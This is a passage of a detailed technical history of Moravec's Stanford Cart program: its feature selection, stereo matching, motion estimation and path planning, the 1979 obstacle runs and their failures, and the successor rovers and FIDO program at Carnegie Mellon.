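| 10 10 50 / 10 50 50 / 50 50 50 | diagonal edge | 3,200 | 3,200 | 4,800 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 10 10 / 10 50 50 / 10 50 50 | corner | 3,200 | 3,200 | 4,800 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 10 10 50 / 10 10 50 / 10 50 50 | edge between vertical and diagonal | 4,800 | 1,600 | 4,800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

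In the corner window, for example, the top row adds nothing to the horizontal sum. Each of the other two rows has one step from 10 to 50, which adds 40², or 1,600, so the sum is 3,200.

The last window shows a weakness that Moravec acknowledged. An edge that runs midway between two of the four directions leaves all the sums above zero, so the operator sometimes selected such edges. He suggested adding sums for the directions in between, which would have taken more time. The operator also tended to select places where the outline of a near object crosses something in the distance. These crossings look like corners but don't correspond to a single point in space, so the program can't assign them a definite distance. Moravec expected that a really good way of rejecting them would need much more computing than his measure did.

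The operator scored windows spaced half a width apart across the whole picture, and kept a window only if no other window that overlapped or touched it scored higher. Each decision involved 25 windows, including the candidate. If the operator had simply kept the 30 highest-scoring windows, they might all have been on one sharply patterned object. Comparing neighboring windows let a dull object supply features too, as long as nothing beside it was more distinctive.

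Moravec described the interest operator as a version of an idea by Pingle and Thomas that needed less computation. They chose windows whose brightness varied widely and that also passed a separate test for corners. He thought his version worked better in low-contrast areas because it compared each window only with its neighbours.

The whole process took about 75 milliseconds on the KL-10. Moravec gave this time for a picture of about 260 by 240 pixels with windows of 6 by 6, although elsewhere in the same chapter he wrote that the program used windows of 3 by 3 on the half-size copy. These may well be the same windows, since 3 pixels in the copy span 6 in the original. The timing supports this reading. At the 1.8 MIPS that Bell and colleagues gave for the KL-10, 75 milliseconds allows 135,000 instructions, or about nine for each pixel of the half-size copy. A full-size picture would have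 left about two per pixel, too few to calculate four squared differences. So halving the picture's width and height probably made the operator about four times as fast. It also averaged out some of the noise, to which differences between adjacent pixels are very sensitive, but it meant that the operator missed the finest detail.

Choosing only about 30 features was a much bigger compromise. The program did not model solid objects, so it could plan a route straight through anything on which the operator had found no features. Moravec raised this objection himself and answered that the program applied the operator again at every stop. An obstacle in the Cart's way filled more of the picture each time, so it would probably yield a feature or two eventually. He conceded that the program still sometimes missed very small or very smooth objects.

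### Finding a feature again

To describe each feature for the correlator, the program cut a window of 6 by 6 pixels around it from the picture and from each of the picture's smaller copies. The window covers about a seventh of the scene in the smallest copy and shows a small area in sharp detail in the original. With five sizes of picture, each description contains 180 numbers.

To find the feature in a second picture, the correlator began with that picture's smallest copy, which was 15 by 16 pixels. It tried the coarsest 6 by 6 window at all 110 possible positions and noted where it matched best. The matching area covered 12 by 12 pixels in the next larger copy, where the correlator tried the next finer window at all 49 positions. It repeated this on each larger copy until it found a 6 by 6 area in the full-size picture.

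Moravec compared this with the obvious alternative of sliding a single window over the whole full-size picture. For windows of 8 by 8 pixels and a picture of 256 by 256, the numbers of pixel comparisons are

*plain search: 249 × 249 × 8 × 8 = 3,968,064*

*coarse to fine: 5 × 81 × 8 × 8 = 25,920*

An 8 by 8 window fits into the full picture at 249 positions in each direction, or about 62,000 in all. It fits into a 16 by 16 area at only 9 positions in each direction, or 81 in all. The coarse-to-fine search checks 81 positions at each of the five sizes, so it needs about 150 times fewer comparisons than a search of the full picture.

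The coarse-to-fine method has less of an advantage when the program can narrow the search in advance. When the camera moved along the slider, features shifted only sideways, so the correlator searched a narrow horizontal band. If the band were 16 pixels high, a plain search would take 143,000 comparisons, only about 5.5 times as many as the coarse-to-fine method. But after the Cart itself had moved, a feature might appear almost anywhere, so the method had its full advantage.

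Moravec thought this shortcut made the search more reliable as well as faster. A plain search compares a small patch without regard to its surroundings, so it often finds something similar in an unrelated part of the picture. He called this a jigsaw puzzle effect. His search began with coarse windows, which included the surroundings and were less sensitive to noise and to changes in shape. However, each search looked only inside the area that the previous one selected, so the correlator couldn't recover if an early choice was wrong. Moravec found that the coarsest searches rarely made mistakes. Overall, the correlator was wrong for about 10 percent of features when the two pictures were taken from positions about two feet apart.

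### How the correlator scored a match

At each position the correlator needed a number for how alike two patches were. With *a* and *b* as the brightness of corresponding pixels, after subtracting each patch's average, Moravec used

*match = 2Σab ÷ (Σa² + Σb²)*

Two identical patches score 1. Because the averages are subtracted, making a patch uniformly brighter or darker doesn't change the score. A change in contrast lowers it, but only a little at first. If two patches differ only in that one has 20 percent more contrast, the score is 0.98. At double the contrast it is 0.8, and at triple it is 0.6. A blank patch scores 0 against any patch with some detail.

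The simplest alternative was to add up the squared differences in brightness. This would have been ideal with a perfect camera, but the Cart's camera responded differently across the picture, and its response changed with the lighting and the battery voltage. The usual remedy, normalised correlation, divides Σab by the square root of Σa² × Σb². This measure ignores contrast, which was useful information because it changed little between real pictures. It also gives zero divided by zero for a blank patch, so the program would have needed a special test for blank patches. Moravec's formula avoided both problems and took less computation, since it replaced a multiplication and a square root with an addition and a halving.

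He derived it from the angle between two lines of best fit, and the neat result made him suspect that "a more elegant derivation exists". There is a short one, because the formula can also be written as

*match = 1 − Σ(a − b)² ÷ (Σa² + Σb²)*

The score is therefore 1 minus the squared difference between the patches, measured as a share of their total variation.

The fast code was also based on squared differences. Here *A* stands for the brightness values of the feature being sought and *B* for those of the patch being compared with it, both before subtracting the averages. The correlator could calculate everything that involved only *A* once, in advance. At each position it then needed three sums, ΣB, ΣB² and Σ(A − B)². It looked up numbers in a table that packed each value and its square into a single word of memory, so that one addition could update two sums. It also generated new machine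 code for each feature with the pixel values built in, so it needed no instructions to control a loop. This reduced the work to three instructions per pixel. Moravec saw a way to remove one of the three by calculating ΣB and ΣB² beforehand for every position in the picture, but this was worthwhile only when many features lay in the same area.

Moravec estimated that a pixel comparison took about 1 microsecond and the search of one 16 by 16 area about 10 milliseconds. These figures don't quite agree, because the search compares 64 pixels at each of 81 positions, and those 5,184 comparisons would take about 5 milliseconds. The 10 milliseconds looks like the better figure, because at 1.8 MIPS the three instructions for each comparison take 1.7 microseconds, and the whole search takes 8.6 milliseconds. Five such searches make up the 50 milliseconds per feature.

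Searching a whole new picture for 30 features thus took about 1.5 seconds. A plain search would have taken 2 minutes at 1 microsecond per comparison, or nearly 4 minutes at the speed implied by the 10-millisecond figure.

### 36 distances from eight searches

At each stop the camera moved along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart. The program chose features in the fifth picture and searched for each one in the other eight. Any two of the nine pictures form a stereo pair, so there are 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs, and each gives its own estimate of the feature's distance.

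Pairs of pictures taken farther apart give more accurate distances. The Cart's lens covered 60 degrees across 256 pixels, so a feature 5 metres away shifts by about 3 pixels when the camera moves 6.5 centimetres and by about 23 when it moves the full 52. A one-pixel error puts the feature anywhere from 3.7 to 7.7 metres away with the shorter move, but between 4.8 and 5.2 metres away with the longer one.

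Moravec combined the estimates in a histogram that kept a running total of the evidence for each possible distance. It used the inverse of the distance because the shift is proportional to that, so a one-pixel error is equally large for near and far features. Each pair added a small bell-shaped curve centred on its estimate. The curve was narrow for widely spaced camera positions and broad for close ones. Its area depended on how good the matches were, and the program reduced it if the feature seemed to have moved up or down, which the slider could not have caused. The highest peak gave the distance, but if that peak was below a threshold, the program discarded the feature.

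Moravec wrote that two or three correct matches out of eight usually outweighed the errors. They could do so because correct matches all agree with one another and with the middle picture, where the feature's position is known from the start. With the middle picture included, three correct matches give four consistent positions, which form six pairs.

| Correct matches out of eight | Pairs that agree on the true distance | Other pairs |
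|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35 |
| 2 | 3 | 33 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 26 |
| 8 | 36 | 0 |

The other pairs form a majority in every row but the last, but their estimates usually differ from one another. Wrong matches could produce the same false distance only if the feature's apparent shift happened to grow in proportion to the camera's movement. Suppose the histogram is 20 times as wide as a typical curve. Thirty scattered estimates then overlap to an average height of 1.5, and a peak of six correct estimates stands out clearly. With two correct matches, the correct peak is only three and the average is about 1.7, so a chance cluster of wrong estimates could sometimes be higher.

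If the correlator is wrong 10 percent of the time and its errors are independent, fewer than three of eight matches will be correct for about one feature in 43,000. With an error rate of 40 percent, this would still happen for only 5 percent of features. In practice the errors were not fully independent, because a false corner where a near edge crosses a far one, or a patch with too little detail, makes errors more likely in every picture.

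In this stage Moravec used more computing time to gain reliability. Eight searches took 0.4 seconds per feature, or 12 seconds for 30 features, whereas a single pair of pictures would have needed 1.5 seconds. He limited the time by searching only from the middle picture, since a separate search for each of the 36 pairs would have taken 54 seconds. This also meant that no search had to match pictures taken more than 26 centimetres apart, although the longest stereo pair spanned 52. However, the 36 estimates share errors, and one bad match spoils eight of them.

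### Working out how the Cart had moved

The Cart still had no wheel sensors, so the program estimated the Cart's movement from the pictures, a technique roboticists now call visual odometry. Moravec called it motion stereo, the same name he used for his earlier attempt with a fixed camera.

After the Cart moved, the correlator searched the new middle picture for the features measured at the previous stop. Slider stereo then measured their distances from the new position. Each feature found again had two sets of coordinates in space, one relative to the Cart's previous position and one relative to its new one.

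Some of these pairs of coordinates were wrong, because the program matched each feature only once between the old middle picture and the new one, with no other pictures to correct a bad match. To find the errors, the program relied on stationary objects staying the same distance from each other when the Cart moves. For every pair of features, it compared the distance between them before and after the move, and divided the discrepancy by the error it expected from one-pixel mistakes. It then added up the results for each feature.

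Suppose there are four features, A, B, C and D, and D is mismatched. The discrepancies might be 0.5 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 0.4 for B and C, but 9 for A and D, 7 for B and D, and 8 for C and D. Each feature's discrepancies then add up to 10.3 for A, 7.9 for B, 9.2 for C and 24 for D. The program would delete D and subtract its contributions from the other totals, leaving 1.3 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.2 for C. It kept deleting the worst feature until the largest remaining error was within the expected range. Typically 10 to 20 features survived. The program added them to its map if they were not already there and permanently discarded the rest.

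This pruning took very little computation. Twenty features have only 190 distances between them, whereas checking every subset of those features would mean trying more than a million. But the pruning works only if enough of the matches are correct. If most are wrong, it can discard the correct ones and keep a few wrong ones that happen to agree.

The remaining task was to find the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that best carried the new coordinates onto the old ones. In the notation of vectors, Moravec minimised

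*error = Σ |pᵢ − (R qᵢ + t)|² ÷ Uᵢ²*

where *pᵢ* is the position of feature *i* as seen from the first stop, *qᵢ* is its position as seen from the second, and *Uᵢ* is the combined uncertainty of the two. Dividing by the uncertainty gives less weight to distant features, whose positions are less accurate. The program also included its own prediction of the move, suitably weighted, in this calculation, although not in the pruning before it.

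The shift is the easy part. For any given rotation, the best shift is the one that makes the weighted average positions coincide:

*t = average of p − R × average of q*

Substituting this leaves an error that depends on the rotation alone. A rotation in three dimensions has only three degrees of freedom, but its matrix has nine entries, which are related by nonlinear constraints. Moravec's program first ignored the constraints and solved nine linear equations for the nine entries. Because of measurement errors, the resulting matrix usually stretched and skewed space slightly as well as rotating it, so the program adjusted it to a pure rotation. The adjusted rotation was close to the answer but not accurate enough.

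For the final stage he described the rotation as a turn by an angle *θ* about some axis, and represented it with a quaternion. This is a set of four numbers, cos(*θ*/2) and the three components of the axis direction multiplied by sin(*θ*/2). Their squares add up to 1, so any three of them determine the fourth. The best rotation is where the error stops changing with respect to each of the three, which gives three nonlinear equations. Moravec tried hard to solve them exactly and failed, so the program used Newton's method:

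*new parameters = old parameters − slopes × (matrix of how the slopes change)⁻¹*

Each step moves to the point where all three slopes would be zero if they changed at a constant rate. The formulas were so long that Moravec used Macsyma, an algebra program from MIT, to generate them. They filled about a page of code.

Newton's method usually needed only four or five steps. When the positions contained large errors, it sometimes failed to settle, and the program then started again from a random rotation, up to several hundred times, and kept the best result. Even then the whole calculation took only one or two seconds, because the program added up the products of the coordinates once, before the first step, so the time for each step didn't depend on the number of features. Moravec gave up very little accuracy here, since Newton's method reached the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The accuracy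 of the result was still limited by the matches that had survived the pruning.

### A route between circles

The path planner treated every feature as a possible obstacle. Moravec described each one as a fuzzy ellipsoid whose size reflected the uncertainty of its position. The program simplified the ellipsoids to spheres, ignored any close to the floor or higher than the Cart, and projected the others onto the floor as circles. It represented the Cart, which was about a metre square, as a 3-metre circle.

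The program calculated where the floor should be, rather than detecting it, from the height of the camera and its tilt, which Moravec measured with a protractor and level before a run. This would have failed on hilly ground, but he considered it adequate because the program was too slow to take the Cart further than about 20 metres.

The planner treated the Cart and the obstacles as circles. It then shrank the Cart to a point and added the Cart's radius to every obstacle, which left the steering problem unchanged. The shortest route, like a string pulled tight between start and finish, consists of straight lines that touch the circles and arcs that follow their edges.

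Two separate circles have four such lines between them, because a route can pass either circle clockwise or anticlockwise. With *n* obstacles, there are 4*n*(*n* − 1) points where a line touches a circle. The Cart's map sometimes held 100 obstacles, which gives 39,600 points. The exact method treats each point as a junction in a network and uses a standard algorithm to find the shortest way through. The time this takes would appear to grow with the fourth power of the number of obstacles, but Moravec reduced the growth to about the third power by using the fact that each point leads to only about 2*n* others.

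The method that needed less computation gave each obstacle only two junctions, one for each direction of travel around it, so 100 obstacles had 200. It did not distinguish between points of arrival on the same circle. It added the length of the arc to a route's total, but sometimes too late to affect the choice. If the obstacles were points, this would make no difference. The larger the circles, the more often the method can choose a route that isn't the shortest.

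In random tests with about 50 obstacles, the method that needed less computing found the best route about 90 percent of the time, and its other routes were only slightly longer. Moravec wrote that in tests with 100 obstacles, the answers differed trivially about 5 percent of the time. The reduction in computing was well worth these small differences, since the Cart drove less than a metre of each route before planning a new one.

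Moravec gave both running time and storage as reasons for the change, and storage may have been the more pressing one. The replacement method had fewer junctions to process, but it still had to check every line for other obstacles in the way, so its running time also grew with about the third power of the number of obstacles. It needed far less memory, however. The test program for the exact method, which Moravec printed in his thesis, has nine square tables with a little over 2*n* rows each for *n* obstacles. For 100 obstacles, the tables take up about 370,000 words, more than the 262,144 that a PDP-10 program could address. The test program for the replacement method uses eight lists instead, totalling about 1,600 words.

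Moravec's accounts differ on whether the Cart ever used the exact method. He noted in his thesis that the Cart program left it out, but wrote in *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance*, a 1981 conference paper, that the program occasionally ran it. If so, it must have been with fewer obstacles.

The planner also had to avoid routes that began with too sharp a turn, because the Cart steered like a car and its tightest turn had a radius of 5 metres. Moravec added two imaginary obstacles of that radius, one on each side of the Cart, which blocked the ground it could not reach directly.

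### Driving the first 0.75 metres

The program drove the Cart along only the first 0.75 metres of the route before stopping for new pictures. Longer moves would have raised the Cart's average speed, but the scene would have changed too much for the correlator to find the old features again. Turning was the main problem. Moravec calculated that the view could swing by up to 15 degrees in one move, a quarter of the picture's width. An arc of 0.75 metres on a 5-metre circle turns the Cart by only about 9 degrees, so his figure may include the half metre that it coasted after the motors switched off.

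Even such a short move required some calculation, since the program could only switch the motors fully on or off. The steering motor took time to act and worked reliably only while the Cart was rolling. To reach the intended position and heading, the program planned a path of two arcs of equal radius, which usually formed a shallow S. Moravec couldn't find a formula for steering and driving at once, so the program simulated the move. If the simulated Cart ended up a metre too far right, the program tried again with a target a metre further left. About five attempts were usually enough.

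In the simulation, the resulting path stayed within a few centimetres of the planned one. The real Cart was less predictable, because its movement also depended on the slope and texture of the ground and on the battery voltage. Under good conditions the prediction was accurate to about 20 percent, so the planner left a margin of about half a metre around every obstacle.

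## What the 1979 runs showed and where the time went

Moravec got the whole obstacle-avoiding system working only two weeks before the laboratory moved to new quarters in 1979. He spent the first week fixing bugs in the Cart's behaviour and recalibrating the camera and the motor model. In the second week, he reports in his thesis, he recorded and filmed three full runs of about 20 metres and two false starts.

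| Trial | Obstacles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two indoor false starts | chair, potted cypress and cardboard tree, with a second row behind | program missed the cardboard tree |
| Indoor slalom | chair, cardboard icosahedron (a solid with twenty faces), cardboard tree | Cart rounded all three, then stuck at a wall |
| Indoor run through two rows | nearly the same as in the false starts | Cart rounded the front row but ran out of time at a gap in the back row |
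| Outdoor run | chair, cardboard icosahedron, cardboard tree, debris | Cart rounded the chair, hit the icosahedron and narrowly missed the tree |

The indoor slalom went best. After one step the program had located the chair, the icosahedron, the tree, a refrigerator and some pieces of cardboard on the floor. It ignored the flat cardboard and planned a route that wound around the three obstacles. After about 16 metres the Cart reached a cluttered wall and backed up several times as newly visible parts of the wall blocked each planned route. Moravec explained in his 1981 paper that, through human error, the destination was about a metre behind the wall.

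On the other indoor course, two overlapping rows of obstacles stood between the Cart and its goal, with the front row about 3 metres ahead. In both false starts, the program detected the chair at once and the cypress after the second move, but it never detected the cardboard tree and planned a route straight into it. Moravec fixed the problem by putting a chair just in front of the cardboard tree. He was filming and had hoped for a long S-shaped path around the ends of the rows, but the program planned a short cut through a gap barely wide enough for the Cart. The Cart was lining up with the gap, in a series of short moves forward and back, when Moravec had to stop the run because the battery was running down and the load on the computer was rising.

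Outdoors, the program began by correctly locating a chair straight ahead and several cardboard obstacles farther off. But after almost every move it greatly underestimated how far the Cart had travelled. By the time the Cart had rounded the chair, the map contained the distant obstacles twice, in different places, and together the copies blocked a route that was clear. Moravec restarted the program to erase the map. The restarted program failed to detect the icosahedron, then 4 metres away, and the Cart ran into it. Moravec moved the icosahedron aside by hand and let the run continue. Near the end, the program detected part of a large cardboard tree just in time for the Cart to squeeze past.

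The Cart didn't reach its destination in either of the two long indoor runs. Moravec called them "nearly perfect", which is fair if he meant avoiding obstacles, although the Cart seems to have passed the front row only because he had put a chair in front of the object that the program couldn't detect. The five trials covered a little over 60 metres and included three serious failures to detect an obstacle. This roughly agrees with Carnegie Mellon University's later web page *Stanford Cart in 1979*, which gives a rate of one blunder every few tens of metres.

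Other accounts are more favorable. Earnest wrote that the Cart crossed a chair-filled room without human intervention. In *Implementation and Performance of a Complex Vision System on a Systolic Array* (1987), Clune, Crisman and colleagues counted the outdoor run as a success.

### About one run a night

Each step took 10 to 15 minutes on a lightly loaded KL-10, so the Cart covered 3 to 5 metres an hour. A course with two or three large obstacles, far enough apart for the Cart to pass between them, had to be at least 15 metres long. A 15-metre course took 3 to 5 hours, and a 20-metre course took about 5.

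Moravec could get a lightly loaded computer only on some nights, between 2 and 6 a.m., and on some weekend mornings. The Cart could cover 12 to 20 metres in four hours, so a full run barely fitted into a quiet night. The battery for the Cart's video system lasted at most five hours.

Three five-hour runs take 15 hours, and a week has only 28 hours between 2 and 6 a.m. Some of those nights were busy, so Moravec had little chance to repeat a course or test one change at a time. Five trials on three courses can reveal faults in a program, but they are too few to measure how often each fault occurs.

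Even finding a fault could take hours. Moravec printed the program's maps from the first eleven stops of an indoor run in an appendix to his thesis, and he noted in the caption for the ninth that the map was drifting. Reaching that point again would have taken the Cart 80 minutes to two hours. Outdoor tests were even harder to arrange because they needed daylight, and other people were using the computer during the day. The sunlit outdoor run therefore probably took place on a weekend morning.

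### Where 15 minutes went

In the thesis, Moravec estimated that about a third of the running time went on extracting good pictures. Perhaps half of the rest went on array operations, which repeat simple arithmetic over large blocks of numbers, as the correlator does, leaving about a third for everything else. In his 1983 report on the Cart, he similarly divided a 15-minute step into three roughly equal parts, and estimated how much new equipment at Carnegie Mellon could shorten the first two.

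| Work | Time in 1979 | Remedy | Time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing nine pictures | 5 minutes | better digitizer, under a second per picture | 9 seconds |
| Reducing pictures, finding and matching features, pruning | 5 minutes | array processor, nearly 100 times as fast | 3 seconds |
| Maintaining the map, planning, drawing diagrams | 5 minutes | tighter code, at twice the speed | 2.5 minutes |
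| Whole step | 15 minutes | all three | 2.7 minutes |

By these figures, the program would run about 5.6 times as fast. Moravec's thesis projected a factor of five, which is reasonable because he expected to double the speed of only some of the later code. Removing the time for pictures and array operations would make the program three times as fast, with 5 minutes left. Doubling the speed of code that took 4 of those minutes would cut the total to 3 minutes, giving a factor of five.

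At 3 minutes a step, a 20-metre run would have taken a little over an hour, and three runs would have fit into a quiet night. The fivefold speedup would have helped testing a lot, although the Cart would still have spent nearly all its time standing still.

Capturing pictures took a third of the time, mostly because the laboratory's digitizer had a poor sync detector, the circuit that detects where each line and picture begins. Stored pictures were often missing lines or had rolled vertically, so the program digitized 30 raw images for every picture it needed. It then averaged the largest group of nearly identical images, since spoiled images were expected to differ from one another. Averaging also reduced noise and increased the number of grey levels from 16 to 64.

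Nine pictures required 270 raw images, 30 for each, which a television camera delivers in 9 seconds. Most of the five minutes must have been spent moving the camera and data around and comparing and averaging the images. A faster computer would have shortened this work, but a better digitizer would have made most of it unnecessary. Clune and colleagues, who put the number of raw images per picture at 24, concluded that unreliable hardware was the main limit on the Cart's performance.

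### What the routine timings leave out

The five minutes for low-level vision are harder to explain. The times that Moravec gave for individual routines come to much less.

| Routine | Time per step on the KL-10 |
|---|---|
| Interest operator, one picture | 0.075 seconds |
| Slider stereo, 30 features in eight pictures | 12 seconds |
| Finding 30 features again after a move | 1.5 seconds |
| Motion solver | 1 to 2 seconds |
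| Total | about 15 seconds |

This is about 2 percent of a step. The list leaves out some work, but that work doesn't seem to account for the rest of the time. Clune and colleagues reported that a VAX took about a second to make the reduced copies of a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The Cart's nine pictures together had about twice as many pixels, so reducing them should have taken about 2 seconds on a VAX, and less on the faster KL-10. The program also sometimes filtered the pictures. The essay gives a figure of 10 seconds per filter on the KA-10, so filtering nine pictures on the KL-10 would have taken about 19 seconds. All this comes to about 35 seconds and leaves more than four of the five minutes unexplained.

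The appendix with the maps contains no timings, and the 1983 report lists the tasks in each third of the step but does not time them separately. One possible explanation is that the routine timings count only processor time, while the 10 to 15 minutes are elapsed time, which includes waiting for the disk and for other users. Memory was also short. Nine pictures and their smaller copies, at six bits per pixel, would fill about 123,000 words, nearly half of what a PDP-10 program could address. The program may therefore have spent much of its time moving pictures to and from disk.

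The last five minutes are easier to account for, at least partly. With 100 circular obstacles on the map, 19,800 lines are tangent to two of them, and checking each line against the other 98 obstacles takes about two million checks. If each check took 50 instructions, this would take the KL-10 close to a minute. The program also drew diagrams of its map and plans at every stop, which helped Moravec find faults but played no part in steering the Cart. He used some of the diagrams in the thesis.

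The gap affects any estimate of how much time greater reliability would have required. Moravec wrote that the program was so slow that improvements which slowed it further were "just about out of the question". One such improvement would have been to match each feature eight times between stops, as slider stereo did within a stop, instead of once. At 50 milliseconds a search, the seven extra searches for each of 30 features would have added only about 10 seconds to a step. But if the searches filled the five minutes, each took about a second, and the change would have added nearly four minutes.

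The fivefold projection was conservative. According to Clune and colleagues, a successor program at Carnegie Mellon took 30 to 35 seconds per step on a VAX, a slower machine than the KL-10. But the program used two pictures per step instead of nine, so it was not doing the same work.

### Why the runs failed

The trials went wrong for several different reasons, and only some of them had to do with speed.

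| Problem | Immediate cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cardboard obstacles | few features up close, which the pruning then deleted | plan around features before pruning them |
| Wrong positions outdoors | too few correct matches between stops | use the predicted move in the pruning |
| Moving shadows | 10 to 15 minutes between sets of pictures | faster program |
| Unfinished run through two rows | falling battery and rising computer load | faster program |
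| Cart stuck at the wall | destination set behind the wall | correct destination |

Moravec had made the white cardboard trees and rocks to match diagrams from a three-dimensional drawing program, and he later called them "a terrible mistake". The vision program never missed a chair in front of the Cart, but it missed the cardboard obstacles half the time. It usually tracked five to ten features on a nearby chair and, at best, two to four on a cardboard obstacle.

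The cardboard was easier to detect from 10 to 15 metres away, because the background behind its outline hardly shifted as the camera moved. Up close, the background shifted so much that a patch on the outline looked different in each picture, and the blank faces had nothing for the interest operator to select. Moravec noted the irony that Shakey, an earlier robot at the research institute SRI, could work only among plain blocks of this kind, because its program looked for edges. He suggested adding an edge-following method to his own program, though edge finding took a lot of computing and worked poorly in richly textured scenes.

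Moravec found a simpler remedy when he examined what the program had measured before each collision. In every case, slider stereo had correctly located a few features on the obstacle, but the program failed to match them after the Cart moved, and the pruning deleted them. In one example illustrated in his thesis, the pruning removed too many features and the Cart later hit a cardboard tree. He concluded that the planner would have avoided all the worst of these failures if it had used the features from before the pruning. The Cart would occasionally have swerved around something that wasn't there, but the pruning would still have kept such false obstacles out of the permanent map.

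The outdoor position errors started with poor pictures. The scene combined white cardboard in direct sunlight, deep shadow and a narrow range of greys in between, a wider range of brightness than the camera and 64 grey levels could capture. When the icosahedron filled a tenth of the view, an automatic circuit reduced the camera's sensitivity until the background was almost black. The correlator then sometimes found too few correct matches for the pruning to work.

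The program's prediction of each move could have made the pruning more reliable, but the pruning did not use it. Moravec later thought one could call this a trivial bug. He changed the pruning to treat the prediction as one more tracked feature, with a heavy weight, and ran the program on the recorded pictures from the outdoor run. Almost all the position errors disappeared.

This test is good evidence about what caused the errors, but it used the same run in which Moravec had found the fault. It also can't show that the Cart would have completed the course, because a program with a correct map would have chosen different routes and taken different pictures.

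The moving shadows are the clearest case of slowness causing an error. They shifted by up to half a metre between steps, and the interest operator often chose their sharp edges. The pruning was poorly suited to catching them, because shadow edges that move together stay about the same distance apart, just as fixed objects do. The program underestimated how far the Cart had gone. Shadows moving in the Cart's direction would have caused this error, but Moravec does not say which way they moved, so this is only a possible explanation. With steps of 3 minutes instead of 15, the shadows would have shifted by only about 10 centimetres.

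Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had helped with most aspects of the Cart work in its last two years, wrote in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that the moving shadows confused the program's position estimates and caused the robot to fail. But the recorded pictures contained the same shadows, and the changed program still estimated the Cart's position well. The shadows probably made the errors worse, but better use of the prediction was enough to remove most of the errors without a faster computer.

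Moravec also wanted a better vehicle. He thought sensors on the wheels and steering would almost certainly have made the outdoor run succeed, because the program could have estimated each move much more accurately. If the Cart bumped into a cardboard tree the program hadn't seen, touch sensors would have let the program add the tree to its map, back up and go around. A small onboard computer could have reported these measurements and stopped the Cart without waiting for a radio command. He also proposed a robot about 40 centimetres across, because the Cart weighed about 100 kilograms and was too wide for standard doors.

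He never tried even the software changes on the moving Cart, because the laboratory's new quarters were too cramped to drive it in.

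## Stereo navigation on the Carnegie Mellon rovers

At Carnegie Mellon, Moravec set out to build the better vehicle he had wanted and to give it more computing power. The Mobile Robot Laboratory's later web page *Occupancy Grids in 1984* gives 1980 as the year he founded the laboratory, while its *Autonomous Mobile Robots Annual Report 1985* (1986) gives 1981. The Office of Naval Research funded the work, hoping to eventually use it in underwater robots. The laboratory chose the Cart's old task of reaching a destination without hitting anything, and a second task of finding a door, opening it and going through.

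### Pluto, Neptune and Uranus

Moravec designed the first robot, the CMU Rover, which the laboratory later named Pluto, for both tasks. The cylindrical robot was 1 metre tall and 55 centimetres across, and stood on three wheel assemblies. Each assembly had one motor to drive it and another to steer it, so the robot could move in any direction while turning. This would allow a simpler arm, because the robot could move its whole body instead of a shoulder joint.

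The design had about a dozen onboard processors to run the motors, sensors and radio links. The vision program would run on a VAX, a time-shared computer of about 1 MIPS, with help from an array processor, which performs the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Moravec had picked out one that could do 100 million arithmetic operations a second, and he hoped to make the system at least ten times as fast as the Cart's.

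Moravec called Pluto "nearly operational" in February 1983 and "nearly immobile" in August 1985. It moved well with one wheel running at a time, but shook badly when all six motors ran together. A robot on a flat floor can move in only three independent ways (forwards, sideways and turning), so six motors can easily work against one another. Each motor had its own processor and control program, which could not correct for the forces from the other five. The laboratory started a separate research project on controlling such vehicles, and the work on doors stalled.

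To continue the vision experiments, the laboratory built Neptune, a tricycle with one powered front wheel. A cable supplied mains electricity and carried pictures and commands. The motors turned at a fixed speed, so a single onboard processor could control distances and angles by timing the motors, without wheel sensors. Gregg Podnar wrote in the Mobile Robot Laboratory's report that one machinist made nearly all the parts in about a week. Neptune carried two fixed cameras and a ring of sonar rangefinders, and it worked in the rain under an umbrella.

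According to Podnar, Neptune became reliable in early 1984, so the laboratory spent its first three or four years without a dependable vehicle for vision experiments. A faster vision computer would not have shortened the wait, just as it would not have helped with the Cart's transmitter.

The third robot, Uranus, was a simpler attempt at Pluto's job. Its four Swedish-made wheels had free rollers around the rim, set at 45 degrees. When the wheels on opposite sides turned in opposite directions, the robot moved sideways. It had only four motors, so they could conflict in just one way. The laboratory planned to give Uranus an arm for opening doors, with a gripper taken from a janitor's tool for changing light bulbs. In January 1986 the laboratory was still working on Uranus's control system, and the stereo experiments used Neptune.

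### Two pictures instead of nine

Charles Thorpe and Larry Matthies rewrote the Cart's program and called it FIDO, for "Find Instead of Destroy Objects". Thorpe wrote his doctoral thesis, *FIDO* (1984), about it. The program followed the Cart's cycle, but at each stop it took only two pictures, one with each camera, and tracked about 40 features.

Matthies and Thorpe (1984), in *Experience with Visual Robot Navigation*, described the main changes as fewer pictures, more constraints on matching and a move towards a different way of calculating motion. Using two pictures gave the program only one stereo pair instead of the Cart's 36, which at first made it less reliable. To compensate, Thorpe and Matthies used what they knew about the cameras and the robot's movement.

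| Constraint | Reason | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Epipolar line | a sideways camera shift moves features only sideways | search a band about a tenth of the picture's height |
| Near and far limits | objects lie between 1.5 metres away and infinity | search only part of that band |
| Flat floor | the robot does not rise, pitch or roll | solve for three numbers instead of six |
| Predicted move, in the search | motor commands give a rough new position | search a small window for each known feature |
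| Predicted move, in the pruning | a correct match should agree with the prediction | treat the prediction as another feature |
| Predicted move, in the solver | the prediction is itself a measurement | include it in the final fit |

Moravec had already tested the pruning change on pictures recorded during the Cart's outdoor run, and it later became part of FIDO, a working system.

Thorpe also looked for better features. In *An Analysis of Interest Operators for FIDO* (1983), he identified defects in a simple interest operator and built a new one without them, but the two performed almost identically. In further tests, each operator chose 40 features, and an experimenter judged by eye whether the correlator had found them again to within a pixel or two. Between 60 and 90 percent of the matches were correct, depending on how difficult the pictures were and whether the constraints were on.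 Moravec's operator did slightly better than the others and only slightly worse than choosing features by hand. With this correlator, a better operator could therefore improve matching only a little, and the constraints made much more difference.

Thorpe's new path planner laid a grid over the floor and gave each point a penalty, which was higher near obstacles and in places the cameras had not seen. It found the route along the grid with the lowest total penalty, then shifted the route's points sideways to reduce the total further. If the cameras should have seen an obstacle but the program failed to match it, the obstacle's penalty fell at each step. This made false obstacles fade from the map instead of blocking the way, as duplicate obstacles had done on the Cart's outdoor run, but a real obstacle would also fade if the program lost track of it.

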